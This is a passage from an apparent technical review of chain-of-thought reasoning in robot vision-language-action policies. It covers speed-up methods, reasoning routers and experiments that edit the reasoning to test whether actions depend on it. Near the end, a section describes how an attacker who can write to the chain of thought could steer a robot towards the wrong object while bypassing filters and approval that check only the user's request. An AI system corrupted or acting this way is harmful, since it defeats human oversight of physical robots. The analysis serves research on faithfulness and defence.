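Duan and colleagues tested both on LIBERO, with 400 attempts per policy, and on a Franka arm, with 180. They also ran the two older ECoT variants, with the asynchronous one restricted to a single GPU, and a quantised ECoT, which stores the network's weights at lower precision.

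| Policy | LIBERO success | Time per step | Real-arm success | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 70.3% | 5.0 s | 64.0% | 5.6 s |
| ECoT, 5-step | 66.5% | 3.5 s | 47.8% | 4.3 s |
| ECoT, asynchronous | 71.0% | 3.7 s | 62.8% | 4.2 s |
| ECoT, quantised | 75.3% | 2.2 s | 62.2% | 2.4 s |
| Fast ECoT | 80.0% | 2.2 s | 63.3% | 2.5 s |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 77.5% | 0.7 s | 70.0% | 0.7 s |

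The synchronous version is 2.3 times as fast as ECoT in simulation, but so is quantised ECoT, which any user could set up with standard software. The asynchronous version is the main advance, at about seven times ECoT's speed. It still runs at about 1.5 Hz, less than half the rate Chen and colleagues measured without reasoning on the same kind of card. The background requests probably slow action prediction because they share the GPU with it.

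Fast ECoT leads by almost 10 points on LIBERO, about three standard errors, but its speed cannot explain this because the simulator pauses while the policy computes. Most of the lead comes from the long tasks, where success rose from 45% to 69%. Duan and colleagues suggest that conditioning on the previous chain smooths out abrupt changes in the reasoning. On the real arm, where speed could matter, the asynchronous version leads ECoT by six points, or 1.2 standard errors, so even a large cut in delay had no clear effect on success in these household tasks.

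The 5-step version scored 16 points lower on the real arm, a drop of about three standard errors, which casts doubt on the favourable result from 25 trials in 2024. The two studies used different robots and tasks, but the larger one suggests that freezing high-level text can hurt performance. Outdated text may also have hurt the asynchronous version of Fast ECoT. On LIBERO-Object, where success depends on the positions of objects, it scored 75%, against 83% for the synchronous version, though with 100 attempts each, that gap could be chance.

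An operator can still read a complete chain, but the current action used text from the step before, or from earlier still in the asynchronous version. Fields can also contradict each other, because a new movement phrase follows from an old subtask. By a measure that Duan and colleagues devised, actions depended less on the text in the asynchronous version than in ECoT. They also note that reusing text stops helping when the reasoning changes quickly from step to step.

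### Decoding the action in parallel

The action itself can take many tokens. A chunk of ten actions with seven numbers each takes 70 tokens, or almost half a second at the time per token estimated above. *DeepThinkVLA* generates its reasoning one token at a time, then uses parallel decoding to produce the numbers of the action together.

This removes the time spent generating action tokens but not the reasoning text. For ECoT, where seven of 350 tokens encode the action, it would save about 2% of the generation time. The method suits policies with short reasoning chains and long action chunks.

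In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA took 1.2 to 1.4 seconds per step on the four LIBERO suites, about four times as long as OpenVLA without reasoning. Its average success rate was 96.0%, against 77.4% for OpenVLA. But on the comparison's other datasets, it scored far below OpenVLA, with 27.9% on BridgeData V2 and 2.1% on RoboTurk. It was evidently not well adapted to those datasets, so its scores there are weak evidence about parallel decoding.

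Nothing is lost in readability. The chain is complete, and the policy finishes it before it decodes the action.

### Replacing the text with a few vectors

A third approach keeps the reasoning but encodes it in vectors instead of words. It builds on models such as ThinkAct, which generates about 250 tokens of reasoning before each action chunk. ThinkAct was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded reasoning that led to a good path for the gripper. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) compresses that reasoning into six vectors, which the network generates instead of the text.

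Nobody can label a vector as right or wrong, so they train the vectors through language. The training has several parts:

1. A teacher model writes several explanations for each example and receives a reward for each. The training keeps the best explanation, τ⁺, and the worst, τ⁻.
2. A student model generates six vectors, z, from the same image and instruction.
3. A small language model, the verbaliser, reads the vectors and estimates how probable each of the two explanations is.
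4. The student learns to produce vectors that make the good explanation more probable and the bad one less so.

The last step uses the loss

L = −log σ( β · [ log p(τ⁺ | z) / p(τ⁺) − log p(τ⁻ | z) / p(τ⁻) ] )

Each fraction compares the probability of an explanation given the vectors with its probability without them. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the preference counts. If the vectors contain no information, both fractions equal 1 and there is no gain.

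Two further losses link the vectors to movement. One brings the student's internal state closer to the teacher's at the point where the teacher outputs its planned path. The other trains five special tokens to predict five points on that path simultaneously. The teacher uses 60 to 70 tokens to write the same points as text. A separate action network then learns to turn the internal states used to predict these points into movement.

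Huang and colleagues report that their student model, with 3 billion parameters, has 89.3% less delay than a ThinkAct with 7 billion. The student is still seven times as fast as a ThinkAct of the same size, so most of the gain does not come from its smaller size.

The compression did not lower success rates. On RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator for two-armed robots, Fast-ThinkAct averaged 65.7% success on the easy version of ten tasks, against 62.4% for ThinkAct and 56.4% for RDT, the action network that Fast-ThinkAct builds on. With randomised scenes, the three scored 26.4%, 24.7% and 22.8%. ThinkAct already had most of the improvement over RDT on the easy version, and the compression may have added a little more.

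People can't read the vectors, but an operator could plot the five points of the path, and the verbaliser can turn the vectors into sentences on request. Huang and colleagues warn that these sentences can be plausible but inaccurate. They add that such errors don't affect the robot's movement, because the action network never receives the sentences. For the same reason, correcting a sentence would not change how the robot moves.

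### LaRA-VLA and the comparison on one GPU

*Latent Reasoning VLA* presents LaRA-VLA, which also compresses what the robot expects to see next. Its training has three stages. In the first, the model learns to write ordinary reasoning text, predict the visual features of the next camera image, and output action tokens. In the second, learned vectors gradually replace all the text tokens. The vectors must still support the predictions of the next image and the action, which keeps them informative. In the third, an action expert replaces the action tokens and learns to produce continuous movement from the model's internal states.

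The paper also times four reasoning models on one A100 GPU.

| Model | Parameters | Generated before the action | Time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkAct | 7 billion | About 250 tokens of text | 7.5 s |
| ECoT | 7 billion | About 340 tokens of text | 4.4 s |
| Fast-ThinkAct | 3 billion | Six vectors and a five-point path | 0.8 s |
| LaRA-VLA | 4 billion | Vectors for the text and the next image | 0.135 s |

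Measuring the models on one GPU removes the largest source of disagreement between studies, but other differences still affect the times in the table. ThinkAct takes 70% longer than ECoT even though it writes less text with a network of the same size, so the delay must depend on more than the amount of text. The times also cover different amounts of movement, because ECoT produces one action per call, while Fast-ThinkAct produces a whole chunk.

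An ablation on SimplerEnv, with its four WidowX tasks, compares text and vectors more directly. Each version made 96 attempts.

| Reasoning | Successes out of 96 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 55.2% |
| Text | 56 | 58.3% |
| Vectors in place of text | 62 | 64.6% |
| Vectors for the next image | 61 | 63.5% |
| Both kinds of vectors | 66 | 68.8% |

The paper concludes that vectors help substantially more than text, but their six-point lead could easily be chance, because with 96 attempts the standard error of a gap is about seven points. The full model's lead over no reasoning is about two standard errors. It is safer to conclude that replacing the text with vectors did not visibly hurt performance.

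LaRA-VLA's reasoning is harder to read than Fast-ThinkAct's because it has no verbaliser and no path to plot. The paper shows that vectors for different parts of the reasoning form separate clusters, which suggests that they have not all become alike, but an operator cannot tell from a cluster which object the robot is about to grasp. The developers limited the model to one vector per reasoning step because vectors tend to become alike as their number grows, and they acknowledge that this may limit what the model can express. Gradually replacing text with vectors also makes training more expensive.

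### VisualThink-VLA's 23-fold speed-up

The largest published gap in delay among these comparisons comes from VisualThink-VLA, which gives OpenVLA a few vectors of visual evidence. On BridgeData V2, Gao and colleagues measured 0.367 seconds per step for VisualThink-VLA and 8.377 seconds for ECoT, which is 22.8 times as long. OpenVLA without the vectors took 0.345 seconds, so the vectors added only 0.022 seconds.

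Two details make the ratio less impressive. ECoT was slower in this test than in any other study cited here, taking eight times as long as the compiled version on the H100. The 0.367 seconds also appear to leave out the work of the separate vision models that supply the evidence, since the paper's appendix describes it as an offline step before the policy runs.

Their internal test is a fairer measure of the delay that text adds, because it gives one system the same evidence as either vectors or text. Averaged over five groups of datasets, a step took 0.343 seconds without evidence, 0.395 with vectors and 1.428 with text. A step with text therefore took 3.6 times as long as one with vectors, not 23 times. Success was no lower with vectors than with text.

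On the real arm, attempts took 25.6 seconds on average with the selected vectors, compared with 30.2 when the system used all four types of evidence at every step and 22.7 for OpenVLA alone, which succeeded far less often. A person can read only the list of evidence types that the router selected. This list might show that the robot relied on outlines when grasping, but not what it planned to do.

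### Reasoning only when needed

The methods described so far reason at every step or every chunk, although much of a robot's work is routine. OneTwoVLA, a model from 2025, switches between reasoning and acting within one network. Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) write in *Act, Think or Abstain* that it learned from synthetic reasoning data when to reason, and that it can recover from mistakes during a task. They object that its ability to choose when to reason is tied to that model and cannot be transferred to other policies.

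Their own system adds a small router to an existing policy and leaves the policy unchanged. Before the robot moves, the router takes the internal features that the policy's vision-language model computes from the first image and the instruction, and compresses them into a vector z of 64 numbers. It then measures how far z lies from situations in which the policy succeeded:

S(z) = min over k of √( (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k) )

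The successful situations form three clusters. Cluster k is centred at μ_k, and Σ_k describes how widely it spreads in each direction. Dividing by the spread makes a deviation count less in directions where familiar situations vary more.

A small network uses the score to choose one of three decisions. If the situation is familiar, the robot acts at once. If it is clearly unfamiliar, the robot abstains and does not move. In between, the system reasons first. The vision-language model describes the objects and infers subgoals, and the system adds this text to the instruction and recomputes the score. If the situation now looks familiar, the robot acts, and otherwise it abstains. The system does this only once per attempt, so the robot then runs at its normal speed.

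The training data contained successes and failures but no examples of situations where thinking helps, so Izzo and colleagues made artificial examples by blending the features of successful and failed attempts. The middle category therefore covers cases between success and failure, which are not necessarily the ones where a description of the scene would help.

The router delays the first action by 0.52 seconds if the robot acts directly and by 1.61 seconds if it thinks first. In the real-robot test, a compact SmolVLA policy controlled a low-cost arm in three groups of 30 attempts.

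| Situation | Success without router | Success with router | Abstained | Time without router | Time with router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 27 | 29 | 0 | 115 s | 109 s |
| Familiar task, new distracting objects | 11 | 15 | 15 | 190 s | 78 s |
| Unknown objects or ambiguous instructions | 2 | 4 | 25 | 207 s | 25 s |

Average time per attempt fell from 171 to 71 seconds, almost entirely because the robot never began some attempts, not because it reasoned faster. On familiar tasks, the average fell by six seconds. Abstaining is useful when the attempt would have failed, but by the paper's count, six of the 40 abstentions stopped attempts that would have succeeded. Successes rose from 40 to 48 of 90 attempts, a difference of 1.2 standard errors.

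In simulation, with 720 attempts per policy, the router added 23 successes for SmolVLA and 48 for π0, and it reduced success in none of the 24 test conditions. The comparisons include no policy that reasons in every attempt, so they do not show how selective reasoning compares with constant reasoning in success or time. The router also decides before the first movement, so it cannot respond when someone bumps the table halfway through, a limit that Izzo and colleagues acknowledge.

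A person can read the added description and subgoals for attempts that go through the thinking step, but the other attempts have only a score. The text is also generated at the first image, so it does not explain later changes in behaviour.

### Taking the text off the action path

Reasoning dropout and other methods that skip the text at run time avoid the delay completely, but they produce no reasoning to read. NVIDIA's *TacitVLA* policy still writes out its subtasks, but it acts on the earlier ones while it writes the current one.

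TacitVLA differs from the asynchronous mode of Fast ECoT in how the policy was trained. ECoT learned to act on a fresh chain of thought, but Fast ECoT gives it an older one at run time, which never happened in training. TacitVLA's action expert was trained without access to the newest text, so it runs under the same conditions it was trained in.

The time this saves depends on the length of the text. At an estimated 6.5 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter network on a consumer graphics card, a 15-token subtask would delay each call by about a tenth of a second. That matters for a policy that has to react several times a second, but it is much shorter than the two seconds a full ECoT chain takes.

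The drawback is that the newest sentence cannot influence the movement that starts at the same time. An operator who reads "press the button a second time" learns what the policy has just labelled as the current step, not what made the arm move. Correcting that sentence would take effect only from the next call. This limitation did not reduce success in the paper's tests.

The design relies on text that stays true for a few seconds, as a subtask usually does. Movement phrases such as "move left" and the gripper's pixel position go out of date almost as soon as the arm moves, so the fields that helped most in the label studies are also the hardest to generate without delaying the actions.

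## Experiments that edit the reasoning and measure what the robot does

A person can correct a robot by editing its written reasoning only if the robot's movements depend on that text. The experiments below test whether they do by changing the text and keeping everything else the same.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes a simple version of this test for a model that makes decisions such as which way to turn. After the model writes its reasoning, the experimenters replace it with a fixed passage and let the model continue to its decision. In the navigation examples, the passage always describes a right-turn exit and ends with the decision to turn right. It comes from the model's earlier output, so it resembles the text the model normally produces. The test compares p(a | o, l, r) with p(a | o, l, r′), where r′ is the replacement chain.

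### Correcting ECoT in plain language

Zawalski and colleagues used human corrections to edit the robot's reasoning. They chose three hard tasks for the WidowX arm: putting a mushroom in a cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up an object that is not yellow. Without help, ECoT succeeded in 32% of attempts. They then let an operator interrupt once per attempt with a remark such as "release the mushroom now!", which ChatGPT worked into the reasoning chain for the next five steps. Success rose to 80%.

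ChatGPT received the task, the policy's chain, the person's remark and five worked examples, but no image, so all the new information about the scene came from the person. In one example, "you are too low, move up" becomes a chain that ends in "Move up", and in another, "close" becomes "Close gripper". The requested fields run from TASK to MOVE and do not include new coordinates for the gripper or the objects. Much of the help therefore reached the policy as a movement phrase, the part of the chain closest to the action.

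The operator also knew the right answer and could choose when to interrupt, so the gain measures how well a person can steer the policy, not whether the policy could have found its own mistake.

OpenVLA and RT-2-X also received one remark per attempt. These policies write no chain, so ChatGPT rewrote the instruction to include the remark. Both policies gained less than ECoT, possibly because ECoT had trained on phrases such as "move left" at every labelled step, while the other two had learned mostly from instructions that describe a whole task. ECoT's larger gain may therefore come from practice with such phrases as well as from having a chain to edit.

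The size of the gain from correction is uncertain. In the main trial, ECoT succeeded at these kinds of task in 13 of 32 attempts (41%) in the familiar camera view and 16 of 32 (50%) in the unfamiliar one, so the 32% success rate before correction probably comes from a harder selection of cases. If Zawalski and colleagues selected cases in which the policy had happened to fail, some would have gone better on a second try without any correction. They tested only helpful corrections, so their results don't show what a false one would do.

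### Swapping object names

Trinh and colleagues measured both repair and damage in DeepThinkVLA, which writes its chain as plain text before each chunk of ten actions. In their edit, the entity swap, a program replaces each object name in a text with a different one drawn at random from a pool of 29 names in the four LIBERO suites, and uses the same replacement for that name throughout. "Turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cream cheese box", and the chain then describes a knob on the cream cheese box.

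The swapped text stays fluent and is wrong only about the object. The same edit can be made to a one-sentence instruction and to a longer chain, so the two can be compared. Shuffling sentences would leave a single sentence unchanged, and replacing its words with random ones would make it meaningless.

The main experiment used LIBERO-Goal, the suite in which only the text gives the goal. Trinh and colleagues ran each condition 600 times, with 20 attempts per task for each of three random seeds.

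| Condition | Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts clean | Original | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Chain swapped | Original | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Instruction swapped | Swapped | The policy's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Instruction swapped, clean chain supplied | Swapped | Written from the original instruction | 59.3% |

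The last two conditions use the same swapped instructions and starting positions. To supply the clean chain, the program calls the policy twice. In the first call, the policy receives the original instruction and the current image. The program keeps the resulting chain and discards the actions. In the second call, the policy receives that chain with the swapped instruction and outputs the actions that the robot executes. The original goal can therefore affect these actions only through the chain. If the chain only restated what the image shows, supplying it would leave the success rate at about 11.5%.

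### How much a correct chain repairs

Swapping the instruction lowered performance from 97.3 to 11.5, a loss of 85.8 points. Supplying the clean chain raised it to 59.3, which recovered 47.8 points, or about 56% of the loss.

Trinh and colleagues chose this comparison as their main test before they ran the clean-chain condition. They treated the ten tasks as the units of analysis, because attempts at the same task resemble one another. Success rose in all ten tasks. If supplying the chain had no effect and each task was equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all ten rising would be 1 in 1,024. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 32 to 64 points, so the direction of the gain is much more certain than its size.

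The table gives each task's success rate in percent. With both texts clean, every task scored between 92% and 100%.

| Task | Chain swapped | Instruction swapped | Instruction swapped, clean chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 60 | 3 | 90 |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 80 | 10 | 85 |
| Put the bowl on top of the cabinet | 98 | 0 | 72 |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 93 | 30 | 93 |
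| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 87 | 10 | 62 |
| Open the middle drawer of the cabinet | 72 | 0 | 52 |
| Put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Put the bowl on the stove | 83 | 13 | 33 |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 78 | 48 | 67 |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 53 | 0 | 10 |

The clean chain almost fully restored performance on the stove task but hardly helped with putting the wine bottle on the rack. These differences deserve caution, because the program drew only one instruction swap per task and seed, so each task's last two figures rest on three wrong instructions.

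Before the run, Trinh and colleagues predicted that when the instruction was wrong, a correct chain would recover nearly all of the loss, leaving only 5 to 15 points. The remaining loss was 38.0 points, and they report that the prediction failed. They also expected a wrong instruction with a correct chain to cause a smaller loss than a wrong chain with a correct instruction, but the observed losses were 38.0 and 20.8 points, respectively. They had already dropped a formal test of this comparison because with ten tasks it had only a 39% chance of detecting the expected effect. The swaps also differed, since the chain received new replacements in each attempt and the instruction did not. Models differ in whether they follow the chain or the instruction when the two conflict.

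The remaining 38 points may arise because the wrong instruction influences the action directly, or because two contradictory texts confuse the policy whichever one is right. Replacing a word in the instruction with a synonym would change the wording without contradicting the chain, which could help separate these explanations.

A flaw in the input format may also have affected the results. When the program supplied a chain, the markers that open and close the reasoning appeared twice. This happened in the swapped-chain and clean-chain conditions but not the other two. At the one moment tested, feeding the policy its own chain in this way changed the first action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that action's largest position change. The doubled markers contain no information about which object to fetch, so they cannot explain why success moved towards the right goal, but they could have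 made the gain larger or smaller.

The rescue also combines two changes, removing a wrong chain and supplying a correct one. Testing an empty chain with the swapped instruction would show how much each contributes. All the evidence comes from one model in simulation, and LIBERO-Goal was selected because text matters most there.

### Where a wrong chain does little harm

In earlier runs on all four LIBERO suites, swapping names in the chain lowered success by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. Trinh and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, but the differences fit the structure of the tasks. On Long, the scene is mostly enough to identify the task. Each Object task also has its own scene, which may explain why a wrong name lowered success so little there, even though the instruction is supposed to identify the object.

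*DeepThinkVLA* reports an earlier edit test with the same pattern. The test compared the policy's full chain of thought, a masked chain that the action step could not use, and a random chain. The scores match those of the model before its reinforcement learning stage.

| Chain | LIBERO-Goal | Average of the four suites |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Masked | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Random | 60.2% | 85.1% |

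Masking the chain lowered performance by 0.3 points on average, while replacing it with a random chain lowered performance by 11.7 points on average and by 36.6 on LIBERO-Goal. The chain therefore affects the robot's actions, even though the policy performs almost as well without it. With a clean instruction, the network can work out the movement directly, and a wrong chain interferes.

After reinforcement learning, the chain seems to matter somewhat more under unusual conditions. In a simulation with changed joint limits, success fell by 24.4 points with the chain and by 27.7 with the chain masked. The difference is only about three points, and *DeepThinkVLA* attributes it to the reinforcement learning, which rewarded the policy for finishing tasks.

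Duan and colleagues measured how much the action depends on the reasoning by cutting the chain short instead of replacing it. They forced an ECoT policy to act after only the first i reasoning steps and computed the distance ‖A − A_i‖₁ between that action, A_i, and the action A that follows the full chain. A large distance means the missing text affected the action. The distance was notably low when the policy wrote no reasoning at all. They suggest this is because the policy started from OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. They call the measure "action faithfulness", but it captures only how much the action changes, not whether the text describes the change.

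### Edits that change the movement but not in the stated direction

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found much weaker effects in DeepThinkVLA. They ran the same 100 LIBERO-Plus episodes with the policy's chain of thought replaced by different text. Some edits reversed one type of claim, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding" or "grasp" to "release". The table also shows how often the gripper command differed from the one in the original run.

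| Text given to the action step | Success out of 100 | Gripper command differed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own chain | 86 | |
| Correct chain | 89 | 19.1% |
| Reversed claim about what the gripper holds | 87 | 26.7% |
| Wrong object | 87 | 25.8% |
| Reversed spatial claim | 88 | 24.2% |
| Reversed action | 91 | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90 | 22.2% |
| No text | 91 | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. The edits did change the gripper commands, but swapping "grasp" and "release" changed them less often than gibberish did. No edit measurably changed how close the gripper came to the target, and the largest average shift was 1.3 millimetres.

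Differences in design explain part of the conflict with Trinh and colleagues. Karnik and colleagues always kept the instruction correct, so their experiment resembles the swapped-chain condition and includes nothing like the rescue. LIBERO-Plus also draws on all four suites, and in three of them a wrong chain does little harm. But if the 100 episodes were spread evenly over the suites, the losses that Trinh and colleagues measured would average about 8 points. The interval for the wrong-object edit, from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7, narrowly excludes a loss that large. The two teams edited the text differently and used different scenes, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is real.

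Karnik and colleagues also corrected chains of thought while the policy was generating them. They trained a separate model to estimate whether an unfinished chain would turn out correct. When the estimate is low, their method, TRUST, favours next words that raise it. In DeepThinkVLA, TRUST raised the share of correct statements about what the gripper holds from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by another vision-language model. Over 1,509 episodes, however, task success went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The correction changed the outcome of about one episode in ten, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

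The same method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one example, the model based its reasoning on the green light for traffic going straight, although its own lane had a yellow left-turn arrow. When the reasoning was changed to mention the arrow and call for stopping, the car's predicted path slowed to a halt. On 300 difficult simulated clips, correcting the reasoning lowered the number of clips with collisions from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%).

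Some of that improvement may be due to chance. Karnik and colleagues defined the difficult clips as those where the uncorrected model had strayed furthest from the reference path, and a second run without correction might have avoided some of those errors. Their published rates for all 888 clips imply that collisions on the other 588 rose from 98 to 104, which could also be chance. Paths became about 5% more accurate over the full set, so the driving result does not depend on the selected clips alone.

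### What an edit establishes

The rescue on LIBERO-Goal shows that DeepThinkVLA's actions depended causally on its chain of thought under the tested conditions, because nothing else available to the action step specified the original goal. It does not show that the chain the policy ordinarily generates gives the real reason for its movement.

In an ordinary run, the instruction and the chain both name the stove, and either might be enough to send the arm there. If an experimenter changes the chain to "cream cheese" and the arm goes to the cream cheese, the result shows that the chain can steer the arm when it contradicts the instruction, but not which text produced the movement when they agreed. This matters in practice because DeepThinkVLA succeeds almost as often when masking prevents the action step from using the chain.

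An edit also tests only the words it changes. The entity swap replaces object names, so it cannot show whether the policy acted because "the robot arm is positioned near the stove" or because of some other detail in its explanation. Testing each stated reason would require editing it separately and changing the scene to check that the reason appears only when it is true.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define a much stricter standard, mechanistic faithfulness. With z₁ to z_K for the steps of the chain, they require that

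p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, z₁, …, z_(k−1)) = E[ p(a | z_K) ]

Here do(z_k = z′) means overwriting step k with z′, and E averages over the steps that the policy writes after the edit. The image o does not appear on the right-hand side, so the completed chain must contain everything that determines the action, and the image can affect the action only through the chain. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right even when the road continues straight.

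DeepThinkVLA does not meet this standard on LIBERO-Goal. When its chain named the wrong objects, it still completed the original task in 76.5% of attempts, so the instruction and image must have guided many of those movements. Few manipulation policies could meet the standard, because placing an arm's fingers around a handle requires detail from the image that a sentence rarely contains.

### Repair and corruption through the same text

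A chain of thought can redirect a robot towards the wrong object as well as the right one, which is why Trinh and colleagues call it a "control surface". In their experiment, swapping the chain lowered success by 20.8 points even though the user's instruction was correct.

Success rates do not show whether the robot went for the wrong object or failed in some other way, so Trinh and colleagues watched five attempts at turning on the stove with a swapped chain. In the three that succeeded, the chain named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene. In the two that failed, it named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Most objects in the pool of names are absent from the LIBERO-Goal scene, so deliberately naming an object within reach might cause more failures than the average suggests, though five attempts at one task are weak evidence.

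An attacker would need access to the software between the step that writes the chain and the step that produces the action, but not to the room or the camera. Trinh and colleagues point out that instruction filters, command confirmation and human approval all check the user's request, not the chain. They did not test any defence, or attackers who adapt their text to the policy.

An operator's honest mistakes can enter the chain the same way. In the ECoT test, ChatGPT rewrote the chain without seeing the scene, so a wrong remark from the operator would have gone straight into the text that guides the arm. Hi Robot's spoken interruptions carry a similar risk, although its high-level policy sees the current images before it writes a command. Hiding the chain from users would not prevent an attack, which depends on write access inside the system, and operators could no longer see when the text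 names the wrong object.

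## Whether stated plans match what the policy does

Zawalski and colleagues suggested using ECoT's chains to find out why a robot failed, but warned that a policy could still depart from its written plan. They found that chains and actions usually agreed, but they did not publish a count.

Agreement between the stated plan and the arm's movement does not show that the plan caused the movement, since the network can produce both from the image. ECoT's training also encourages agreement, because the movement phrases in its labels come from the recorded movements. The text and the movement are more likely to disagree in scenes unlike the training data, where the network may get one right and the other wrong.

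### The gap between a plan and its outcome

Wu and colleagues study these cases. With r for the plan and o(t) to o(t+H) for what the cameras record while the robot carries it out, closing the gap between a plan and its physical outcome means minimising

L = −E[ R(o(t), …, o(t+H), r) ]

R is high if the images show that the robot achieved the planned step. E averages over the actions the policy might sample and the ways the world might respond.

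The policy starts from π0 and switches between writing text and acting. Each piece of text lists the whole plan, the completed steps and the current step. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the training labels by marking when each step ended in videos of the LIBERO demonstrations, and people checked every label.

Wu and colleagues report that when the policy was trained only on demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks, all the text it generated on those tasks was correct. The robot still completed only 92% of its 500 attempts, so about one attempt in twelve failed despite a correct plan. For their other tests, they report only task success and did not count mismatches between plans and actions.

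### Choosing an action that fits the plan

Wu and colleagues try to make a policy's actions match its stated plan without retraining it. Their method, SEAL, relies on the policy sampling its actions at random, so the same plan can lead to a good grasp on one try and a bad one on the next.

1. The policy writes the next step and samples ten action sequences for it. Each sequence continues until the policy signals that it is ready to write again.
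2. Ten copies of the simulator run the sequences and return the images that the policy needs to continue each one.
3. GPT-4o receives an image from the start of the task, two images from the end of a sequence and the text of the step. It judges whether the robot achieved the step.
4. The robot executes the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

The table gives success rates for policies trained on all 100 tasks of LIBERO-90 and the long suite. The learned critic is V-GPS, an earlier method that also picks among ten samples. It scores each short action chunk by its estimated chance of leading to success, without simulating the outcome.

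| Test | π0, no reasoning | π0 with learned critic | Reasoning policy | Reasoning policy with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects in the scene | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New camera view and background | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of known tasks | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

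Each score comes from 500 attempts, or 650 for the new combinations, so chance is unlikely to explain any of SEAL's gains over the reasoning policy. The gain on familiar tasks may be smaller than the table shows, because the published results for the individual tasks give the reasoning policy a score of 91%, not the 89% in the table.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, warn that a policy can score well on tests with reworded instructions or altered objects by replaying nearly the same movement and ignoring the change. Tests with new object combinations are harder to pass this way. They use starting scenes from the demonstrations but ask for a different pair of objects, such as soup and butter instead of soup and tomato sauce, so a replayed movement puts the wrong object in the basket. Both the reasoning and the check on its outcome helped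 a great deal on these tasks.

When the camera moved, by contrast, the policy that reasoned without a check did no better than the one that did not reason. In the task of putting a bowl in the bottom drawer and closing it, π0, which does not reason, succeeded in 72% of attempts, the reasoning policy in 2%, and SEAL, which adds the check, in 32%.

SEAL also needs a policy whose samples differ enough to give it a good option. When trained on only ten tasks, the policy succeeded on 16% of new combinations with SEAL and 18% without it. SEAL improved the score by three points with a medium-sized training set and by 15 with the largest. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy with more varied training is more likely to stray from its own plan, but also more likely to include a good sequence among its ten samples.

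### What the check depends on

SEAL still failed 47% of the new combinations with ten samples to choose from, so many failures must recur across samples or get past the checker. If failures were independent, a step that fails half the time would fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. For milk and butter, the reasoning policy never succeeded and SEAL succeeded in 4% of attempts, while π0 without reasoning succeeded in 24%. The published results do not show whether the plans were wrong in these cases or the policy could not carry them out.

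The predicted outcome of an accepted sequence always matches the actual outcome, because once GPT-4o accepts a sequence, the program sets all ten simulators to its final state. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the scene, and either would make mistakes. Suppose a predictor and checker together accept 80% of good sequences and 20% of bad ones. If half of the policy's samples are good, 80% of the accepted ones will be good, but if only one in ten is good, that figure falls to 31%. Prediction errors therefore matter most in unfamiliar scenes, where good samples are rare.

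Wu and colleagues found that even with perfect simulation, GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object, and it did worse when other objects blocked the view. Each query took 7 to 10 seconds, so a real arm would have to pause before every step of the plan.

The check also can't detect a wrong plan, because GPT-4o receives the current step and not the user's instruction. If the user asks for soup and the policy writes "pick up the cream cheese", SEAL makes the robot more likely to pick up the cream cheese. It would also make the robot more likely to follow a plan that someone had tampered with, such as the plans with swapped objects tested on DeepThinkVLA.

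*RoboThink* (2026) also tries to correct execution that drifts from a correct plan, but it uses a separate reasoning agent that watches the robot and estimates the drift. The policy learns to produce a corrected plan from this feedback. Some training examples contain feedback about a different drift, paired with the correction for that drift. This should teach the policy to respond to the content of the feedback, not just its presence. The approach does not need ten simulated futures, but the agent has to judge the drift correctly.

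SEAL's gains do not require the plan to influence the robot's movement. For example, a policy might write "pick up the soup" and then grab an object at random. If the checker keeps only the sequences that end with the soup in the gripper, the robot will appear to follow its plan perfectly, even though the plan had no effect on its movement. Measuring how much the plan influences the movement requires a different test.

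### Cutting the chain short

The action-faithfulness measure of Duan and colleagues is such a test. It compares the action A_i that an ECoT policy outputs after only its first i reasoning steps with the action A that follows the full chain:

AF(i) = ‖A_i − A‖₁

The right-hand side is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions.

In a made-up example, a robot has to pick up a mug. Each action has seven numbers. The three rotations are zero, the gripper stays open at 1, and the other three values are in arbitrary units.

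| Fields written before the action | Forward | Left | Down | Gripper | Distance from final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASK and PLAN | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Also SUBTASK | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Also MOVE, "move left" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The full chain | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

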